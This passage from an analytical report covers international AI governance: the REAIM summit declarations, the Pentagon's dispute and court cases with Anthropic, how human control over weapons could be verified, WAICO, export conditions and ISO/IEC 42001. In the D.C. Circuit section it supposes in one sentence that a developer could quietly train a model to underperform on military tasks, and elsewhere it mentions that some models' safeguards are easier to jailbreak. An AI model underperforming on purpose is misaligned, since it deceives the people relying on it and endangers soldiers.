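| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | US forces, and suppliers indirectly | Human judgment over force, and senior review of many autonomous weapons | Exemptions, waivers, or a new version |
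| NATO principles, 2021 | Member states, politically | Lawful, accountable and governable AI | Each ally interprets them itself |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states, politically | Ten measures on oversight, testing and training | No penalty for ignoring them |
| China's working paper, 2022 | Nobody, unless a treaty follows | A ban on weapons with five characteristics | Leave out one characteristic |

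### From The Hague to A Coruña

The United States and China were among the roughly 60 governments that endorsed the Call to Action at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. Some later press accounts wrongly leave China out. The text was general enough that neither country had to concede anything to endorse it.

About as many governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September 2024, including the United States but not China. The blueprint was more specific than the Hague text, and it restored the provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Washington had dropped from its own declaration. Two months later Biden and Xi agreed to much the same principle, so it can hardly have been China's only objection to the blueprint.

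The United States and China both opted out of a joint declaration on military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), who wrote that report for Reuters, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Ukraine and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel.

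*Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026), is much more practical than its predecessors. It calls for legal reviews of weapons, audit trails across a system's life cycle, incident reporting, and training before operational use. Testing should tie each system to the uses the military has validated it for. For instance, a drone tested against tanks in a desert would need new tests before anyone sent it to find snipers in a city.

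The document uses soft language. States "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" clear chains of command and explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". Even the firmest items, such as conducting legal reviews, are things the signatories only "invite" everyone to do. The document builds on the Seoul blueprint but does not repeat the blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons.

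The summit documents became more detailed between 2023 and 2026 but no more binding, and the United States and China, the two countries whose conduct matters most, withdrew one after the other. Even if both had signed, the documents alone would not have changed any of the five counts. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, which has advised successive summit hosts, says that putting the principles into practice is a priority of the A Coruña document. That work now falls largely to medium-sized powers, which can still require the audit trails and incident reports in their contracts with American and Chinese suppliers.

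### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, an American company's own limits on military AI conflicted with the US government's demands. Court records make this the best-documented case of its kind.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department evidently did not consider these prohibitions dangerous at the time. While they were in force, it gave the company a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts were undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for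 Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In that part of his memo, he promised to clarify "Responsible AI" and wrote "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

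Amodei gave a technical reason for each limit in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, social media posts and shopping data on millions of people. No human staff could read them all, but a model could combine them into a file on each person without any change in the law.

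Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the military could not do without it.

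Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, while Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply chain designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the department's research chief, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed the memo justifying the designation, and in it he called Anthropic a hostile party.

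The government's main argument, which is stronger than its social media posts, is that an elected government answers to voters for its military operations and a software supplier does not. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. In support, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military could phone for permission if it needed an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

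Anthropic replied that it had not objected to that operation, and Amodei had told the department so before the designation. It also argued that it could not interfere with a deployed model. Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and each new version goes through security tests that Anthropic does not run.

### How two courts reached opposite results

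Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had dropped its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The main remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was its public criticism, and Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speech. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

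The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could exclude Claude under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

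The two courts also disagreed about why the department acted. The Washington majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company advocated AI regulation. This is plausible, since that term had blocked agreement in the negotiations for months. It fits less well with Hegseth's announcement, in which he denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology.

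Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, not an honest refusal. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would, too, have to accept the secretary's terms or be officially labeled a security threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, likewise argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

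The majority's reasoning is awkward for safety because it applies equally to other developers. They all train each new version of their models, and so "manipulate" them in this sense. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that describes OpenAI's models as well. Anthropic differed in having written its limits into a contract. A company that quietly trained its model to perform badly at the same tasks would be harder to catch and pose a greater risk to soldiers.

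On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

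### What happened to the limits

The military did not wait for the judges before moving most of its classified work to other suppliers. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% had already moved, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The new suppliers include OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break in February, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

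Anthropic's two limits were strict and contractually binding, but compliance went almost unchecked because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used its model. If an analyst had used Claude to monitor a million Americans, Anthropic would have learned about it from a leak or a newspaper, if at all.

The Pentagon still has to obey the law, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to its weapons. But the department can rewrite that directive without asking any supplier, whereas it needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract terms that have now been lost. "Any lawful use" therefore removes the one restraint that did not depend on the government's own decisions. The Pentagon hollowed out "responsible AI" by keeping the phrase while removing that restraint.

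Competition with China played a surprisingly small part in the government's reasons. The ones Lin quotes from its memo concern control and trust. A state can dislike a supplier's conditions without having a rival, and an equally demanding Chinese ministry would probably meet less resistance, since no Chinese company has taken its own military to court over such a limit.

The case also complicates the claim that a responsible company makes its country's military AI more responsible. Anthropic gave evidence of contract losses that might reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Few companies would risk that much for a principle they did not hold. Yet its sacrifice led to only about half a year of delay in the classified systems that moved to other suppliers, because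 Hegseth could turn to companies that, as he told Amodei, had never raised such concerns. If every leading American developer had kept the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, do without the best models or force the companies to comply. A statute would be more durable than limits kept by one developer or by all of them, and it would meet the government's fair objection that executives should not decide what the military may do.

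### Why nobody outside can see human control

If Anthropic could not tell how the Pentagon used the company's model, a foreign government has much less chance of doing so. Almost none of the control a person has over a weapon is visible from outside. For example, a missile leaves the same crater whether software chose to fire it or an officer approved the launch after an hour of thought.

Inspectors can learn little about a weapon's autonomy from its hardware. For example, a drone might show its operator each target and wait for a button press before attacking. A software update could remove that wait overnight without changing the drone's appearance. This is one reason the methods of nuclear arms control, which depend on counting large objects such as missiles, work poorly for autonomous weapons.

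Even a full record of approvals might mislead. An officer who approves 120 targets in an hour has an average of 30 seconds for each, but the log would still show 120 human decisions. Whether those decisions amounted to control depends on what the officer could see, how often the software had been wrong before, and whether anyone was free to say no. A military that released enough information to settle those questions would also reveal how it finds its targets.

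Outsiders have to make do with proxies, which show whether an armed force has the habits that human control would require.

Published review procedures are the easiest to obtain. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09 and see which officials must approve a weapon, and US law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. Congress has also required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Foreign governments will not normally see the classified parts, but they can see whether the reports are delivered and whether legislators from both parties complain. China's National People's Congress publishes no equivalent. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, though very few release the results.

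Exercises show more of what soldiers do. An allied officer who sits beside an American targeting team for a week can see whether people question the software's suggestions. However, the organizers choose the scenario, and a team that knows visitors are watching may be more careful than it would be in a real war. Table-top exercises, which the REAIM signatories encourage, show how officers expect to behave, and rivals are more likely to agree to them because neither side has to bring weapons.

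Incident reports, by contrast, concern real events, but they can make a candid force look worse. If two armed forces each had 12 accidents with autonomous systems in a year, and one reported ten while the other reported two, a foreign reader who compared the totals would conclude that the more honest force was five times as dangerous. Reports are more useful when they include details that are hard to invent, such as the fault in the software and the units that stopped using it, or when an auditor outside the chain of command has checked them. The Government Accountability Office's account of the idle council is evidence of this kind, and it also shows why openness can make the American record look worse than a Chinese one that nobody can audit.

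Court cases incidentally provide indirect evidence about the limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has put more on the public record about the limits on one military AI system than any summit declaration has. But courts hear only the disputes that someone brings, and companies content with "any lawful use" have no reason to sue.

Exchanges between militaries give the least proof per meeting, but they may be the most practical option for the United States and China because neither will let the other's engineers read its targeting software. Their officers could still compare what each side means by keeping a human involved, starting with the phrase that Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on in November. Both governments could honor that agreement and still behave quite differently, and it would be better to discover such differences in a meeting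 than through the planned alert channel for AI incidents.

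## Spreading norms through alliances and technology exports

Most governments will never build a leading AI model, so they rent, buy or download one. The United States and China both hope that these customers will also adopt their supplier's idea of responsible AI. Norms, or shared expectations about how people should build or use AI, can reach a country through four channels.

| Channel | What enters the country | What the recipient must do | Where it fails |
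| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared declaration | Definitions and a list of good practices | Nothing that anyone can enforce | Governments sign because it costs them nothing |
| Treaty or membership body | Legal duties, or a seat, contacts and training | Ratify, then change domestic law or pay dues | Few ratify, or the duties are thin |
| Condition attached to technology | Chips, cloud services or models, on terms | Keep to the terms or lose the supply | The supplier sets terms for its own security and relaxes them for other favors |
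| Imitation of a foreign law | The structure of another country's rules | Only what its own legislature chooses | Legislators copy the categories and leave out the penalties |

### The OECD and G7 texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019. Its principles cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but they are not legally binding. A month later the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, a step that did not require the United States or China to change any rules.

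The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more effect than its AI principles. EU legislators used nearly the same words in the AI Act, and so did the negotiators of a Council of Europe treaty. A definition determines which products a law covers, so the OECD text affected the scope of binding rules, though EU legislators wrote the AI Act's duties and fines themselves.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It asks them to test models before release, publish the models' limitations and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' own reports on how they follow the code, and about twenty organizations reported in the first round. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. Still, a customer can hold a company to a published description of its testing more easily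 than to a general principle.

The US government has since become critical of this channel. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House criticized international bodies, including the OECD and the G7, for too often favoring burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. Seven months later, the United States, China and more than 80 other governments endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. The declaration is voluntary, and governments with such different rules probably would not have agreed to it if it were binding.

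### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its secretary general, Alain Berset, lists the United States among the first signatories. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and 16 countries and the EU signed within a year, according to eucrim, a European law journal. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. In June, the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database still showed no date on which the EU would be bound.

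A government that ratifies the treaty must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", an option the United States sought in the negotiations. The treaty does not cover defence, and states may exempt activities that protect national security.

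If a welfare office and a bank use the same software to reject applicants, a person refused a benefit could rely on the convention's safeguards. Equivalent protection for a person refused a loan depends on what the government chose when it joined the convention.

The EU's ratification changes little for European companies, because the EU intends to meet its treaty obligations through the AI Act. The treaty could do more in countries such as Armenia and Georgia, which have signed it but have far less AI law of their own. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the treaty's safeguards do not bind American agencies or companies.

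### What Washington asks of its customers

Export controls give the United States a more direct way to set conditions, because most of the best AI chips are American designs. The Biden administration's January 2025 "diffusion" rule would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over several years, but would have doubled that limit for governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with Washington's. These conditions covered where the chips went and how well their owners guarded them, but not whether anyone tested the models that ran on them.

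Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Governments that might have accepted a security condition resented being ranked. Any scheme that publicly sorts partners by how much their supplier trusts them has this weakness.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, relies on inducements. Groups of companies propose full packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The American sellers must include measures in each package to secure its models against attack, but the order does not call for buying countries to adopt AI safety laws. It leaves limits on buyers mostly to existing export controls.

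Pax Silica, a US-led alliance, began in December 2025 with a focus on supply chains for minerals, chips and computing power. Its non-binding declaration calls for members to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the alliance committed to favoring growth over strict regulation. If a member government takes that commitment seriously, it will be less likely to tighten its AI rules.

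### "Democratic AI" in the Gulf

OpenAI for Countries, a programme to spread "democratic AI", helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The programme's first partner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is a hard test of that definition because its rulers face no competitive elections.

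The conditions in the Gulf agreements mostly concern China. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE agreed to align its national security regulations with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The department required both companies to meet security and reporting rules.

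An earlier agreement, between Microsoft and G42, comes closest to an AI safety condition. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies gave their governments what they called binding assurances on the "secure, trusted, and responsible development" of AI. The full text is not public, so a foreign customer of G42 can't tell whether "responsible" development requires G42 to test models for dangerous behavior or only to track who rents its chips.

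OpenAI could argue that the UAE will build AI with other partners if American companies refuse, and that American suppliers will have more influence inside the project than outside it. G42's record partly supports this argument, because the company accepted some losses to cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and keep access to American technology. The Americans therefore had leverage, but the published terms cover only control of chips and Chinese access. They do not address surveillance of residents or the rights of critics. OpenAI's own usage policies restrict some kinds of surveillance, though enforcing them against the host of a very large data centre would take unusual courage.

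Export terms can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline that ran beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If a government can get looser terms by helping in a war, it has less reason to improve its safeguards to get them.

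### What WAICO's founding agreement says

China's main new means of spreading AI norms is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counted ten African and twelve Asian members, and others including Russia, Serbia and Brazil. Yicai reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia.

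Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four aims for WAICO: people-centred AI that is available to all, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for developing AI, a smaller gap between countries with AI and those without it, and AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and lists its activities, which include matching members that need technology with members that supply it and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards".

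WAICO's members make decisions in a Council, supported by a Secretariat. Two thirds of the members must attend for a decision. They first seek consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, China's foreign ministry spokesman said in a statement carried by Xinhua. If all 38 ratify, at least 26 will have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could outvote the rest. China will have no veto under these rules, although it will have the headquarters and presumably much of the expertise.

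The organization can begin work after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could meet and one could carry a decision. But decisions need a two-thirds majority, so both would have to agree unless one abstained. The worry is still reasonable, because a very small group could settle the rules of procedure before most signatories join. China's legislature ratified on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily, and China was the first country to do so.

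A year before the signing, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cited "corporate voting rights" as evidence of WAICO's openness. Under the agreement Magliveras describes, only member states vote, though companies may give money with the Council's approval.

The only continuing duty he identifies for members is to pay annual contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Any state may apply without showing that it has an AI law or a safety record. He describes no clause that obliges members to test models, report accidents or punish developers. WAICO therefore sets no requirements for AI so far, and nothing has changed on the five counts.

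This is evidently deliberate. Three days after the signing, Xinhua said membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding rules without a new treaty. WAICO can also coordinate shared standards, which a member could later make binding through its own law or contracts.

### How training and equipment carry norms

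The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) may spread norms without adopting any rules. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes this argument in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). He notes that institutions train officials and build lasting networks, which gradually shape what people accept as best practice. Caster fears China will use WAICO to normalize state control of information.

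Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places, or 1,000 a year for five years. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, so an even split would give each about seven places a year. That is few for a national workforce but many for a small regulator. An official from Laos who learned in Shanghai how China registers models might propose a similar register at home. Depending on what the course taught, the register could require tests for medical errors, for criticism of the government, or for both.

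Writing for CEIAS, researcher Veronika Blablová is less sure that WAICO matters much as a norm-setting body. She says it mostly groups together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries, and suggests that norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents. For example, a ministry that runs its services on a Chinese model inherits that model's topic restrictions and security vulnerabilities.

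She adds that studies have found the safeguards of some leading Chinese models easier to get around, or "jailbreak," than those of comparable Western ones. WAICO could make AI safer if it persuaded Chinese developers to test more rigorously, but so far its announced priorities are different. Xinhua's account in July listed training first, then matching supply with demand, then supporting the UN. By contrast, the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of post-Soviet states, put harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

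### The two offers as recipients see them

Officials in poorer countries tend to start with the resources they lack, since a principle such as transparency is not much use to a hospital that cannot afford computers. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 has three main pillars (infrastructure, data, and research and innovation), with governance and ethics as supports. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told a BRICS gathering that July that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires.

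Some scholars think access alone is too modest a goal. The South African researcher Rachel Adams argues in her book *The New Empire of AI* that the industry repeats colonial patterns, with poorer countries supplying minerals, data and cheap labor while others keep the power and profits. On that view, a new data centre may leave a country as dependent as before, whether the United States or China builds it.

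| What the recipient wants | American offer | Chinese offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | The best chips, subject to export licences | Fewer and weaker chips, because China is short of them itself |
| Models | The strongest ones, mostly rented | Open-weight models, cheap or free to run locally |
| Continuity | At the mercy of US policy | Local copies keep working, but future releases are uncertain |
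| Training | Mostly through companies and individual programmes | 5,000 promised places, plus WAICO |
| Freedom from outside rules | Strict on chips and on China, light on AI safety | A promise of few constraints |

Access to American AI has become less predictable since US officials barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Blablová thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the steadier partner.

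China's offer also has a weakness, which Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains in CEIAS. Developers cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download, and competition keeps Chinese companies' profits very low. A country that builds its public services on free Chinese models is betting that these companies can afford to keep releasing better ones and that Beijing will let them.

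Governments have responded by dealing with both sides. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened and WAICO's agreement two years later. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* recounts that South Africa joined WAICO as a founder through its science minister, Blade Nzimande. South Africa has also endorsed the G20 principles, which grew out of the OECD's. Kenya signed in Shanghai too, although Microsoft and G42 had announced a $1 billion data centre project in Kenya in 2024. Neither supplier has so far made exclusivity a general condition, which suits these governments but also lets them sign texts with conflicting ideas of responsibility without acting on either.

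Hárs (2026), a Hungarian international lawyer, argues in *WAICO emerges* that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to repay past favors by signing, because they owe China so much for infrastructure. He offers no evidence that Beijing demanded this, and his own figures fit poorly with his explanation. Only ten of Africa's 55 states had joined by mid-July, though many of the others also owe China money. Kenya's wish for more computing power would explain its signature just as well.

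Leaders who joined WAICO describe its appeal in terms of standing. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in shaping AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, by the Karachi columnist Hasan Muhammad in a Chinese state outlet, describes the organization as an end to "unilateral governance". At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that no "handful of countries" could govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His argument applies to American dominance, but it would apply equally to an organization that one country ran from Shanghai.

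India has gone further than most countries in setting its own terms. It stayed out of WAICO, a decision Hárs attributes partly to Pakistan's membership, and joined Pax Silica during the week of its own AI summit. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from that summit. Smaller countries cannot easily convene the great powers, but some build on models that others publish. Chile's national AI centre led the development of Latam-GPT, which was trained on Latin American material, starting from an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

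### Copying a foreign law

Countries can copy foreign AI rules without an agreement between governments. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by level of risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest, much as the EU's AI Act does. Kazakhstan adopted a law in November 2025 that likewise combines risk levels with a list of banned practices. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar structure in December 2024. All three countries have since joined WAICO, yet among foreign models, their legislation most visibly follows the European one.

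The resemblance does not prove that legislators copied the EU. Sorting products by risk is an old idea, and many countries regulate medicines and machinery that way. Hárs believes that India also looked to the AI Act as a template, but the Indian government concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being. He also thinks delays to the AI Act have weakened its influence abroad. Legislators in Indonesia, for example, have less reason to copy a rule that the EU has postponed.

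Rules can weaken as they spread from one country to another. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in putting extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and health care, but its penalties are much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. Under the EU law, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to 3% of that revenue, or $300 million, for breaching most duties. The Korean law was still a gain for South Korea, which had no comparable law before, but a company comparing the two fines would have more reason to worry about the European regulator.

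### Where a rule travelled with the technology

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips because it feared they were reaching China. In July, Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship American AI chips. The minister's account makes it unusually clear that Malaysia adopted the rule because of the United States. The rule strengthened a requirement by making it binding and attaching penalties, but it covers only the movement of hardware. A Malaysian company can run a dangerous model on a chip that stays in the country without breaking the rule.

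Data protection provides an example closer to safety. Japan wanted European companies to be able to send personal data there freely, but the EU would allow this only if the data kept essentially the same protection. Japan's privacy regulator therefore adopted binding supplementary rules, which took effect in January 2019. They widened the category of sensitive data and tightened the conditions for sending data on to other countries, but they apply only to data from the EU. A Japanese company can therefore give a customer in Paris stronger protection than one in Osaka, as one would expect when a country adopts a rule because of a foreign market.

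The EU has even more leverage over Serbia, which wants to join. Caster calls Serbia's place among WAICO's founders a wake-up call for Europe. But WAICO asks Serbia for an annual contribution, while EU membership would require it to apply the whole AI Act. The EU's leverage depends on Serbians believing they will be admitted, and after more than a decade of talks many doubt it.

In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had published that version of Qwen under a standard software licence, which requires users to keep the copyright notices and accept the model without a warranty but sets no safety rules. Singapore did not have to join WAICO, adopt China's registration system or run any tests, though the programme chooses to test the model itself.

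## National interests in technical standards committees

An Alibaba employee leads an international project on the risks of generative AI, although Alibaba sets no safety rules for people who download Qwen. The project belongs to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 voting member countries, 40 published standards and 61 projects under way as of September 2025. American and Chinese experts on the committee have to agree on wording, so its texts should show whether national rivalry changes what a standard requires.

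### ISO/IEC 42001 from proposal to law

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage the AI it makes or uses. In the original proposal, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 5394*, the standard's sponsors suggested that governments could base regulation of many industries on outside certification, and that this would be more flexible than prescriptive rules for each sector.

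A proposal becomes a project only if the member countries vote for it and at least five of them promise to supply experts. *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2020) listed 42001 among the committee's new projects in September 2020. A working group then wrote drafts, and national bodies collected public comments on a full version around the start of 2023. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December that year. ISO/IEC (2023) reminded voters on the cover of the final draft that national regulations might one day refer to the text. The standard came out on 18 December.

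ISO considers consensus reached when no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, even if some members disagree. The committee's leaders judge when the experts have reached that point. In the final vote, two thirds of the voting members taking part must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO does not count abstentions or objections without a technical reason. If only the 49 voting members took part and none abstained, 13 objections would block a standard. The United States and China have one vote each, so either would need 12 other members to block a text and 36 to pass one.

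The standard that came out of this process requires an organization to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It does not set a performance threshold for any model. ISO/IEC wrote that the text "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organizations to combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. A company could conform to it and still sell a model that performed badly on safety tests, provided it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures.

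Countries quickly adopted ISO/IEC 42001, though adoption did not oblige any company to follow it. India adopted it unchanged in July 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024). China has also adopted it, and by 2026 it was a European standard, which BSI lists in Britain as *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

Colorado came closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 binding force. In May 2024 it passed a law that required companies using AI for important decisions about people to run a risk management programme aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, a similar framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or another recognized one. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, explains that companies following such a framework could also use that as a defence if the state's attorney general sued them. But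 a state working group later deleted the references to outside standards from its proposed revision. That revision became the basis for a narrower law in 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Neither the original law nor the revision had any obvious connection to China.

ISO/IEC 42001 still has some legal weight elsewhere. Texas offers a defence to companies that follow the NIST framework or another recognized one, and California makes leading developers disclose how far they use national and international standards. Fryc adds that American courts often look at industry standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Ignoring ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore count against a developer in a lawsuit, even where no statute mentions the standard.

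### Why trade rules matter

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also give international standards weight. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation follows such a standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise.

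If Brazil required every medical scanner that uses AI to pass a test Brazil had designed itself, an American or Chinese manufacturer that failed could ask its government to challenge the test as disguised protectionism under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Brazil would then have to justify the test. The challenge would be much harder if Brazil used an ISO test. The agreement covers goods, however, so it applies more clearly to a scanner than to a chatbot that a hospital subscribes to online.

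The same rule benefits any country that gets its own standard accepted internationally. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) warn that China can push a domestic standard through a weakly run international body and then require it at home as the "international" one, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage. They mean the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments.

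### Where national interests enter

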